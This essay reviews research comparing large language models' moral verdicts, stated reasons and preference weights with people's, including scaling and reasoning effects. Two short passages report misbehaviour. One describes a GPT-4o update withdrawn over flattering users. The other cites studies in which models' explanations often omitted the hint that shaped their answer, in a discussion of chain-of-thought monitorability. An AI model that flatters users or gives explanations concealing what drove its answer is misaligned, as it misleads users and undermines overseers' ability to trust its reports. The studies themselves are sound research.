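Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models change their verdicts when people do. They started with 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They then stressed the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, making the hostages "your family". To keep format effects out of the results, they averaged 60 answers per scenario across three question formats and both orders of the options.

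Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts of similar size: 8 points for stressing the benefits, 11 for vivid suffering and 12 for close relationships. Stressing the benefits had the largest effect on most models, while close relationships had the largest effect on people. However, the difference between 8 and 12 points could be due to chance in a survey of this size.

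Sauter and Schirmer also compared two kinds of agreement with people. One is the share of basic scenarios on which the model and people both favoured breaking the rule, both opposed it or were both undecided. The other is the correlation between the model's shifts and people's shifts across the scenarios:

| | Agreement on basic scenarios | Correlation: benefits | Correlation: suffering | Correlation: relationships |
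|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

They conclude that whether a model matches people's basic verdicts is largely separate from whether its judgments shift as people's do. OpenHermes is the clearest example, with the lowest agreement in the table and the two highest correlations. Among the other five models, though, those that agreed more with people also tended to shift more like people, so it is safer to say the two are partly separate.

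The human data also limit these correlations. If the 132 participants were divided evenly among the four versions of each scenario, about 33 people judged each version. The difference between two such groups would vary by about 12 points through chance alone, as large as the average shift. Even a perfect predictor of people's shifts would then have a correlation well below 1. With only 20 scenarios, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to 0.7.

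A model can closely match people's judgments on a fixed set of cases and still not respond to changes that would alter those judgments. If 40% of people and 40% of a model's answers favour killing the gang leader, the gap is zero. If the hostages are then changed to family members, and support rises to 52% among people but stays at 40% for the model, the gap becomes 12 percentage points.

### The right concerns with the wrong strength

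A model's moral judgments can differ from people's because they reflect different concerns, or because they give the same concerns too much or too little weight. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026), a workshop poster at the ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a way to tell these apart. Chun had 40 models rate 3,032 online comments from a hate-speech dataset, then estimated how strongly six moral concerns, such as fairness and purity, predicted people's and models' ratings. For each of 50 groups that the comments targeted, this produced six weights for people (R) and six for each model (C).

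- Orientation is ½(1 + R·C / (|R||C|)). It is 1 if the two sets of weights are in the same proportions, whatever their size.
- Calibration error is √(Σ(Cₖ − Rₖ)² / 6), the typical difference between matching weights.

Here is an invented example with only two concerns, so the sum is divided by 2 instead of 6:

| | Weight on harm | Weight on loyalty | Orientation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
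| People | 0.4 | 0.1 | | |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Model A gives each factor twice the weight people do, so halving its weights would fix it. Model B gives the most weight to the factors people weight least, so rescaling would not help. Their calibration errors are nearly equal because that measure also rises when the proportions are wrong. The ratio of the overall size of the model's weights to that of people's would separate the two faults better, since it is 2 for Model A and 1 for Model B.

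Orientation accounts for 76% of the variation in calibration error among models and 56% among human annotators, so by that measure the two are more closely related in models. Chun argues instead that orientation and calibration go together in people but not in models, because calibration error falls steeply as orientation improves among annotators (a slope of −1.32) but only gently among models (−0.27). These slopes measure how much calibration error changes with orientation, which can be small even when the relationship is close.

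Chun also warns that a good median score can hide problems. Of the 13 models that looked well aligned at the median, 12 still had the wrong orientation for at least one targeted group. This isn't surprising with 50 groups, because even if each independently had only a 5% chance of showing the problem, 92% of models would show it for at least one. It is more useful to know that the closed models' failures were concentrated in political categories, since those are the ones to check first.

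The Moral Machine's crash dilemmas are another case where models' preferences differ from people's in strength. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) measured how confidently 32 open models chose between two groups of potential victims. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are close to undecided about whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident in both kinds of choice.

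Kwon and colleagues then added randomness through dropout, which disables some of a model's internal connections as it answers. They measured the distance between each model's averages and people's averages on the nine factors (the square root of the summed squared differences). At the higher of two dropout settings, this distance shrank for 24 of the 32 models, falling from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B.

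This doesn't necessarily mean that the models became better at recognising which dilemmas divide people. Randomness can weaken all of a model's preferences, including any that are too strong or point the wrong way. A model that chose by coin toss would average zero on every factor, which is about 1.07 away from the human averages published by Awad and colleagues. Without dropout, 22 of the 32 models were further away than that, so making them more random could bring them closer without improving their judgment.

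### Resembling different people

Some of a model's steady lean may come from resembling a population with a different makeup from the one surveyed. Suppose 80% of younger people and 40% of older people accept the cancelled move, and a survey includes equal numbers of both. The survey result is then 60%. A model that answers "acceptable" 80% of the time is 20 points above that result, but it matches the younger group and is 40 points above the older one.

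Real differences between groups can be large. In the Moral Machine data, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan and Indonesia than in the rest of the world. A model that matched respondents from those countries would appear to undervalue the young if a researcher compared it with the worldwide average.

The same problem affects the results on models siding with users. In the 2025 preprint of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues note that their human responses probably reflect American norms and aren't meant as an ideal for models. Forum commenters may also be harsher than the friends a poster might have asked.

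To measure the mismatch, researchers need to record who each annotator is and compare the model with each group. Picking the closest group afterwards can mislead them. With 25 people in a group, the share who answer "acceptable" is typically off by up to 10 points, so if there are many groups, one is likely to match the model by luck. It is safer to find the closest group on half of the cases and check the match on the other half.

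Telling the model which group to represent works only if the model can predict how that group answers. Hu and colleagues found that models had particular trouble on SimBench when simulating specific demographic groups. A gap that remains after such an instruction could therefore come from the model's lack of information about the group.

### Departures that developers intend

Developers may want a model to disagree with the public. Visitors to the Moral Machine website were more likely to spare characters of higher social status than those of lower status, with a difference in probability of about 0.35. Many people would want a model to refuse to rank lives this way. A model that ignored status and matched the visitors on the other eight factors would still be about 0.35 away from them.

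The German commission's proposed rule goes further and excludes all personal features. If a model ignored age, status, fitness and gender but otherwise matched people exactly, its distance from them would be √(0.49² + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²), or about 0.63. Llama 3.1 70B with dropout would appear closer to people, at 0.55.

Refusals can also be intended, and how researchers score them can change the result. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. When researchers asked o1-mini whether to push him, it said "yes" in 40.1% of replies and "no" in 19.4%, and refused or avoided a clear answer in the rest. Excluding the replies without a clear answer raises the share of "yes" to 67%.

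Training can cause departures from human judgment that developers didn't intend. Dolan reports the suggestion that models are more altruistic than people because developers train them to be helpful and avoid harm, which would make that departure at least partly deliberate. But Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers behind the comparison, told Dolan that training towards what a company and its users considered good behaviour also produced the biases towards inaction and "no". *Social Sycophancy*, by Cheng and colleagues, notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 after people complained about the model's flattery. The withdrawal suggests that the company had not wanted the model to flatter users that much.

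### Whether a smaller gap is always better

The case for always preferring the model with the smaller residual can be put like this:

1. The human reference shows what people judge.
2. Any difference between the model and the reference is a mistake by the model.
3. The measure gives each mistake the right weight.
4. So a model with a smaller residual is better.

The first premise is roughly true if the survey is large and includes the right people. When it isn't, researchers can estimate the sampling error and subtract it.

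Whether the second premise holds depends on the model's task. If a psychologist asks a model to predict how visitors to the Moral Machine website will choose, ignoring social status is a mistake, because the visitors didn't ignore it. If a hospital asks for advice on which patient to treat first, a model that favours an executive over a homeless patient may be closer to those visitors' preferences, but few people would call it a better adviser.

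The third premise is often false even for prediction. A model that matched people on everything except the number of lives, and gave that factor a weight of 0.21 instead of 0.51, would have a residual of 0.30. The model that ignored status would have a residual of 0.35. The first model is therefore better by the usual distance, even though it gives much less weight than people do to saving more lives.

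The argument works for models that predict people's verdicts, if the measure suits the purpose, but not for models that give advice or make decisions, because some of their departures from human judgments are deliberate and defensible.

One reply is that departures should still count against a model until someone explains them. Otherwise, a developer could excuse any gap after the fact by calling it a matter of principle. This seems right, and it gives developers a reason to say in advance on which cases they want a model to differ from the public, and in which direction. Researchers can then check whether the model differs on those cases and no others, and whether it still does so when they reword the question.

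Ignoring social status could pass this test, but saying "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" usually could not, because someone who wanted to know the model's view would get conflicting answers. The preference for inaction is less clear. A developer could defend it as a rule against urging people to intervene, and letting the friend decide about the deer both times would follow that rule. But the developer would have to state that rule and accept that the model's advice then leads to opposite outcomes.

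Explaining why a model's judgment departs from people's also doesn't settle whether the departure is good. People can understand why a model ignores age when deciding whom to save in a crash and still think it should save the child.

Individual people also differ from the average, and we don't expect them to justify every difference. If a typical person's ratings are 1.6 points from the average and a model's are 0.7 points away, the model's unexplained gap is weak evidence of a fault. The evidence is stronger if the gap always runs in the same direction or appears on cases where nearly everyone agrees.

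## Same verdict, different reasons

Machidon and colleagues collected reasons as well as verdicts for 500 ETHICS cases. In one case, a driver is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and says no, "because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong" as its reason.

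A score based on verdicts shows perfect agreement here, but the different reasons could lead to different verdicts on other cases. If the driver had said "because I borrowed this car", the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but there would be no theft. A model that rejected the first excuse only because stealing is wrong might accept the second.

Annotators and models chose their reasons from the same lists. For an excuse, they could say that the duty was impossible to fulfil, or that the excuse was irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. For a wrong act, they could choose any of ten principles, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. They used the same ten principles for excuses that raised a moral issue. For an expectation, they mostly chose between "deserved" and "not deserved".

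### How much the reasons overlap

When people can choose several reasons, researchers often measure agreement with Jaccard overlap, the number of reasons both people chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. Suppose one person calls the cancelled move wrong because of promise-keeping and harm, and another because of promise-keeping and respect. They share one reason out of three, so their overlap is 1/3. The measure is 1 for identical choices and 0 for choices with nothing in common. It also falls when one person lists more reasons than the other. Someone who chose only promise-keeping would have an overlap of 1/3 with someone who chose all three reasons, even though they might not disagree about anything.

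Machidon and colleagues used Jaccard overlap for the lists of principles, and the share of matching answers where only one reason was allowed:

| | Two annotators | Two frontier models | Annotator and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for wrong acts (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles for excuses (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse (share matching) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
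| Reason for an expectation (share matching) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The overlap of 0.350 should be compared with the 0.420 between two annotators, not with 1. The drop is only 0.07 for wrong acts and 0.03 for the principles behind excuses, but a larger 8 to 10 points where people had to choose a single reason.

In the toll-booth case, the models may have agreed with the annotators as often as the annotators agreed with each other. If the third annotator chose "morally wrong", each model matched one of the three annotators, and one of the three pairs of annotators matched. The gap is clearer in the case of someone who says they needn't walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. All three annotators called this excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong.

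As with verdicts, though, the ceiling can be higher than the rate at which two people agree. If two annotators agree on the status of an excuse 63.2% of the time, the ceiling is between 63% and 80% (the upper limit is the square root of 0.632). The models' 54% is therefore 9 to 26 points too low. On verdicts, the frontier models did about as well as another person would, or slightly worse. So the models were further behind people on reasons than on verdicts, at least for excuses.

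That comparison is imperfect because the last column of the table combines the three frontier models with four smaller open ones, which also did worse on verdicts. It also includes cases where the verdicts differ. Someone who finds an expectation unreasonable will usually choose "not deserved", so some of the difference in reasons reflects a difference in verdicts.

The models' reasons also differed consistently from people's. Annotators most often labeled excuses "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. To explain these judgments, annotators cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, but the models rarely cited it. For wrong acts, the frontier models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% compared with 18.4%). The wording of the options could explain some of these differences, since a model might take "morally wrong" to describe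 the whole situation rather than the excuse.

A model's verdict score doesn't show how closely its reasons resemble people's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was much further from the annotators'.

### The range of values people and models mention

Fixed lists can't show which reasons people would raise on their own. For the Moral Dilemma Dataset, Russo and colleagues compared forum users' comments with the "concise explanation" each model gave for its verdict. They sorted the values in these texts into 60 categories, such as autonomy, honesty and child welfare.

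The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy was first on both, with 22.3% of the models' mentions but only 5.5% of people's.

Russo and colleagues also calculated the normalised entropy of the values mentioned on each dilemma, which averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. If 1 means an even spread over all 60 values, an entropy of H is equivalent to 60^H equally common values, or six or seven per dilemma for models and about ten for people.

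This difference is much smaller than the top-ten figures suggest. Applying the same conversion to the whole dataset gives somewhere between 39 and 53 values for people, but only 12 to 18 for models. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from models citing the same values on one dilemma after another, while people's values vary more with the case. (With only about 32 comments per dilemma, some rare values won't appear, so the figure of ten for people is probably too low.)

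### How another model found the values

The results depend on how the researchers identified the values:

1. A language model called Kaleido listed the values in each explanation. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, had trained it on lists that GPT-4 wrote for short situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings.
2. This produced 3,783 different expressions, which a program grouped into 73 clusters by similarity of meaning.
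3. GPT-4o mini named and rearranged the clusters, and five people revised them into the final 60.

The first step may work differently for people and models. In tests by Sorensen and colleagues, all three annotators approved 91% of GPT-4's entries, but they checked whether a value suited a situation, not whether Kaleido could find the values in a comment. Model explanations probably resemble the text Kaleido was trained on, while forum comments contain sarcasm and personal stories. If Kaleido guesses when a comment is unclear, the guesses could make people's values look more varied than they are, or less varied if it adds standard values that the commenter never mentioned.

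The categories could exaggerate the variety of people's values. The 73 original clusters barely separated, with a coherence score of 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The final list still has separate entries for care, compassion, nurturing, consideration and thoughtfulness. If commenters describe one concern in several ways and models always use the same word, people will appear to have more values.

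Some of the models' narrowness is probably real, though. When Russo and colleagues gave models profiles of the values people mention, the top-ten share fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. So Kaleido can find less common values in a model's writing when they are there.

Two other figures are harder to reconcile. Inclusivity was the value people favoured most relative to models, and they reportedly mentioned it 41% more often. But values outside the top ten made up more than three times as large a share of people's mentions as of models', so at least some of those values should show far larger differences. Both figures can be right if the 41% compares raw counts and people mentioned fewer than half as many values in total as models did. In that case, the models' explanations were much fuller than people's comments.

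*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives modest support to the finding of narrowness, using a different method. It mapped the value profiles of people and models, and the models grouped more tightly than any human population, though maps of this kind can distort distances. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models also lean towards the moral foundations that liberals emphasise. Most models gave these more weight, and the foundations that conservatives emphasise less weight, than a representative sample of US adults did. The study describes its results as preliminary because it used few questions and model responses.

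### Polished explanations and brief ones

Differences in writing style are an even bigger problem for a comparison based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Kohlberg, a psychologist, divided moral reasoning into six stages. People at the first two think about punishment and self-interest, people at the next two about social expectations and rules, and people at the last two about abstract principles. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and had other models assign each answer to a stage:

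| | Models' answers | Typical human figures |
|---|---|---|
| Stages 1–3 | 4% | about 30% |
| Stage 4 (rules and social order) | 10% | about 50% |
| Stages 5–6 (abstract principles) | 86% | about 20% |

Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned to sound morally mature without reasoning that way, and call this "moral ventriloquism". But the human figures are rough estimates from earlier literature, and nobody gave people the same prompts as the models. One source they cite, the Moral Machine experiment, recorded people's choices but not their reasons.

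The models' answers also averaged roughly 200 to 390 words, depending on the model's training. Someone who writes only "he'd be breaking the law" would probably be scored at stage 4, even if they could defend the law on principle if asked. Style seems to have affected the scores, because models that wrote denser and more complex prose tended to be scored at higher stages. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the highest stages closely resemble the kind of answer developers train models to give.

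Some models reportedly gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. This is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either choice with reasons from any stage.

A fairer test would have people answer the same prompts at a similar length, or have an editor rewrite both sets of answers in the same style. Researchers can also use measures that depend less on length. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* first counted moral words in models' explanations, a method that can favour longer texts, then repeated the analysis with a classifier that is less sensitive to length. The patterns were consistent, but both analyses compared models only with each other.

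Ratings avoid the problem of style altogether. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, people and models read about a doctor who discovers that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and models rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives from 1 to 6, without writing any explanation. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud:

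| | Moral character | Wish to help others | Wish to harm the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (125) | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |

DeepSeek-V3's ratings of moral character were within about a tenth of a point of people's. But it gave the doctor who reported a much higher rating for wanting to help others, while people saw no difference, and its ratings did not reflect the hostility that people suspected. This is good evidence that similar verdicts can go with different views of the same act, although it comes from one scenario. The ratings also concern the doctor's motives, which may not be people's reasons for their verdicts.

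### Picking out what matters

In the toll-booth case, the most striking moral fact was not the relevant one. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell striking facts from relevant ones in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models and members of the public to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Other people then compared pairs of answers, which did not have to match a human verdict. The study therefore measures how good the reasons seem to people rather than how closely they resemble people's own.

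The first experiment used 12 published cases, most of which make the moral issue obvious. The second used 12 new ones with irrelevant details mixed in, and added answers from professional philosophers. The published scores convert into how often raters would prefer each answer to the public's for identifying relevant features:

| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
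| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Philosophers | not tested | no clear difference |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three of the six models were worse at finding the relevant features, though Claude's answers would still beat the public's about four times in ten. No model differed clearly from the public in giving reasons for the features or reaching a conclusion.

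Kilov and colleagues conclude that familiar test cases make models look better than they are. That is plausible, because models may have seen the published cases in training and the moral content of the new ones was harder to identify. But the second experiment also used new answers from the public, and its raters were mostly British rather than mostly North American, as in the first. Any of these changes could have affected the scores.

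The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers chose the best of about five answers from the public for each case but used each model's first answer. They chose the best of only three answers from the philosophers, which may have hidden an advantage for philosophers. Raters may also have reacted to style, which Kilov and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest having models rephrase the human answers, or having humans rephrase the models' answers.

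### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

The main objection to comparing explanations is that a stated reason may have had nothing to do with the verdict. Researchers test models for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint that influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so even a detailed explanation may omit what influenced the answer. Newer models may do better, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of such tests.

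People's explanations are unreliable too. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse two of each participant's answers on a paper survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of their original answers.

In another well-known demonstration, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people why it would be wrong for two siblings to have consensual, safe sex, and rejected every reason that involved harm. Participants eventually ran out of reasons. *Just wrong?* describes the classic interpretation, that people make moral judgments by intuition and come up with reasons afterwards. But *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* notes doubts about whether participants saw the act as harmless. If they didn't, harm may have been their reason all along.

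The objection does limit what the toll-booth case shows. The models' choice of "morally wrong" is weak evidence of how they reached their verdict, and Machidon and colleagues treat it only as the reason a model gives.

Explanations still matter to the people who read them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the cancelled move, and it says that cancelling was wrong because it was disrespectful, whereas most people might have said that it broke a promise. The verdict is the same, but the user may conclude that a politer message would have been enough. The explanation can have this effect whether or not it describes how the model reached its verdict.

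Testing whether the reasons also affect verdicts would require pairs of cases like the stolen and borrowed cars. If models that cite the theft often accept the excuse once the car is borrowed, their stated reasons help predict where their verdicts will differ from people's. If they still reject it, the different reasons may never lead to different verdicts.

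## Whether the gap shrinks as models grow

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways. It may have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its developers have had more time to improve their data and methods. It may also write out its reasoning before it answers, and it may have had more training on which replies people prefer. If its moral verdicts are closer to people's, any of these differences could be the cause, but building larger models will narrow the gap only if size itself helps.

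### Preference weights from crash dilemmas

The most detailed evidence on model size comes from the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas. Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it drives on, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal. If it swerves into a barrier, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. A model's choice to save the passengers could be based on age, the red signal or the fact that they are passengers, and we can't tell which from one answer.

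Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, separated these concerns with the method that Awad and colleagues had used for people:

1. Generate thousands of scenarios that combine characters and circumstances at random.
2. Ask the model to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2" in each, and discard replies that choose neither.
3. For each factor, such as age, subtract how often the model spares one kind of character from how often it spares the other.

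The result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), a preference weight between −1 and 1. If a model spares the younger group in 700 of 1,000 scenarios that set young against old, its weight for age is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 0.49 for visitors to the website. Because the scenarios are random, young groups are as likely as old ones to be crossing illegally or riding in the car, so the other factors roughly cancel out.

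The distance between a model and people combines all nine factors:

D = √Σ(mₖ − hₖ)²

Here mₖ is the weight the model gives factor *k*, and hₖ is the weight people give it. Because the differences are squared, a weight that is 0.3 off adds nine times as much to the sum as one that is 0.1 off.

A model's average weight can be close to people's even when its choices are not, as with the averaged rankings that Wasson and colleagues found. Suppose people give age a weight near 0.5 whether or not the car swerves. A model that always spares the young when the car drives on, but ignores age when it swerves, would have an average weight of 0.5, although it is far from people in both situations.

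Discarding replies also limits which models researchers can compare. In the 2024 study, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave a clear choice about 80% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version almost never did, so Takemoto left it out.

### How slowly the distance falls

In the 2026 scaling study, Takemoto calculated this distance for 75 model configurations with between 0.27 and 1,000 billion parameters. (Some configurations are the same model with reasoning switched on or off.) The distance fell in proportion to size raised to the power of −0.10. The coefficients of the simplest version of the analysis that allows for differences between model families imply these typical distances:

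| Parameters | Typical distance from people |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 |
| 10 billion | 1.11 |
| 100 billion | 0.89 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 |

Each tenfold increase in model size cuts the distance by about 21%, since 10^−0.10 is about 0.79. Halving the distance takes an increase of 2^(1/0.10), or roughly a thousandfold, which is almost the whole range of sizes in the table. Halving it again would take a model with about a million billion parameters. These figures are sensitive to the exponent, which has a standard error of 0.01. With an exponent of 0.09, halving the distance would take about a 2,200-fold increase, and with 0.11, about a 550-fold increase.

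A fuller analysis that also accounts for release date and reasoning gives an exponent of 0.12, so halving the distance would take about a 320-fold increase. Because of how the analysis treats reasoning, that exponent applies only to models that answer without reasoning first. For models that reason, the same coefficients give an exponent of about 0.06, so a tenfold increase cuts the distance by only 13% or 14%, and halving it would take an increase of about 60,000-fold. That last number is very imprecise, but the slower improvement matters because many leading models now reason by default.

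Model size explains half of the variation in models' distance from human judgments (R² = 0.50, calculated on logarithms). A typical model's distance is about 20% to 25% above or below the trend, which is as large as the change expected from a tenfold difference in size. Large models stay closer to the trend than small ones do.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so Takemoto took estimates of their closed models' sizes from a paper about detecting errors in medical notes. The exponent is so small that getting a model's size wrong by a factor of three changes its expected distance by only about 10%. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) also found the trend among 23 open models alone, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance.

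### What small models get wrong

In the table above, a typical model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters is further from people than a coin toss would be, which has a distance of about 1.1. The same was true of most of the models that Kwon and colleagues tested. Small models must therefore have some preferences that are much stronger than people's or opposite to them. For example, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 preferred to save the smaller group, with a weight of −0.4, while people strongly prefer to save the larger one.

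These models probably don't value saving fewer lives, and may have misread the question. Google's PaLM 2 also leaned slightly towards saving the smaller group, and when Takemoto asked it why, it often replied that this would "result in the death of fewer people". That was false, because saving the smaller group meant that the larger group died.

Some of the fall in distance is therefore probably due to larger models understanding the scenarios better, rather than to their moral preferences becoming more human. Takemoto describes the trend as evidence that moral judgment improves with size, but the distance alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Researchers could help separate them by asking each model who dies in each case and scoring only the scenarios it understood.

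### Later versions of the same model

Once Takemoto accounted for size and reasoning, newer models were no closer to people than older ones. The estimated distance grew by 8% per year, but anything from a 3% fall to a 20% rise would fit the data. Because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, the study can't show much about longer periods.

Comparing successive versions of one model is a more direct test, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto did this for several companies:

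| Model line | Versions, oldest to newest | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 to January 2024; April 2024; GPT-4o | 0.6–0.8; 0.8; 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3; 3.5 (June 2024); 3.5 (October 2024) | 1.2; 0.9; 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | April 2024 preview; later versions | 0.9; up to 1.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 3; 3.1; 3.3 | 0.7; 0.7; 0.8 |
| Llama, 7–8 billion | 2; 3; 3.1 | 1.1; 0.8; 1.6 |
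| Gemma, 2 billion | 1; 1.1; 2 | 1.1; 1.2; 2.0 |

In all six model lines, the newest version is further from human judgments than at least one earlier version. This is hard to reconcile with steady improvement, but it isn't strong evidence that updates make models worse. If distances moved up and down at random, the same result would occur about one time in eight.

The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's distance from human judgments, an effect as large as that of a thousandfold change in size. Llama 3.1 8B, like the small Gemma models, favored saving the smaller group. Each model was tested on thousands of scenarios, so sampling error can't explain the increase. The question format might explain it, since Oh and Demberg found that models are sensitive to labels.

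Other measures don't show steady improvement with newer releases either. GPT-5 missed Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour by more than GPT-4.5 did, although its ratings correlated slightly better with theirs. On their dilemmas about breaking moral rules, Sauter and Schirmer found that newer releases from most companies came down more firmly against breaking the rule. They had chosen these dilemmas for their ambiguity, so greater firmness need not bring a model closer to people. Of the OpenAI models they tested, the one that agreed most often with people was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. (They had human verdicts on only 20 scenarios, so its lead may be luck.)

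### Predicting how groups divide

Larger models also score higher on SimBench, the benchmark on which models predict how a group's answers divide. Hu and colleagues compared models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters and found that each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of points. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 scored −12.0 with 3 billion parameters, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion.

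SimBench scores are based on distances, so this gain can be compared with the one on crash dilemmas. A rise from −12.0 to 27.6 means Qwen's distance from people fell by about 35% as the model grew 24-fold. That is about 27% per tenfold increase in size, a little faster than the 21% for crash dilemmas. This estimate comes from only one family of models, and most of the gain came between 3 and 32 billion parameters.

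Large models often get better data and more careful training than small ones, so even a clear trend doesn't prove that size is the cause. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, largely avoided this problem. They tested 85 base models that shared an architecture and a collection of training text, and differed only in size and amount of training. The models predicted answers to an international values survey, choices in psychology experiments, and changes over time in people's answers to a long-running American survey. Errors fell steadily on all three as the computing power used in training rose a hundredfold.

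This is good evidence that scale itself helps models predict people, at least up to the 12 billion parameters of the largest model. The extra computing power went into longer training as well as larger models, so size doesn't explain the whole effect. But the gains were uneven. Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that scale alone would not improve predictions for at least a third of the psychology experiments. Those included experiments on risky choices, where people's behaviour varies from one session to the next.

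Across the 35 models, general ability explained 60% of the variation in how well they predicted Canadians' answers, but only 6% of the variation for Pakistanis. The link between ability and accuracy tended to be stronger for countries mentioned more often in the training text. If this also holds for moral verdicts, larger models will approach the judgments of some populations much sooner than those of others.

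### Whether reasoning first helps

Takemoto found that models that reason before answering were closer to people, while Hu and colleagues found no meaningful benefit. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in Takemoto's data the benefit depends on size:

| Parameters | Change in distance when the model reasons |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | −30% |
| 10 billion | −20% |
| 100 billion | −9% |
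| 1,000 billion | +4% |

These figures follow from the published coefficients, which imply that the benefit disappears at about 550 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues tested four models with and without extra reasoning. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, has more than 600 billion parameters, and its score rose from 32.9 to 33.2, about what the coefficients would predict. GPT-4.1's score fell from 34.6 to 33.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's also fell slightly, while o4-mini gained about a point from more reasoning effort. The companies don't publish the sizes of these three models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the leading models of their time and are probably large. The studies' results would clearly conflict only if reasoning also failed to help small models on SimBench.

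The tasks may also explain some of the difference. A crash dilemma describes two outcomes, each with several victims, survivors and traffic signals. A small model that lists who dies in each case before choosing is less likely to mix them up. But reasoning can't supply missing knowledge, such as how Kenyans answered a survey. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but at 0.48 with one of advanced mathematics.

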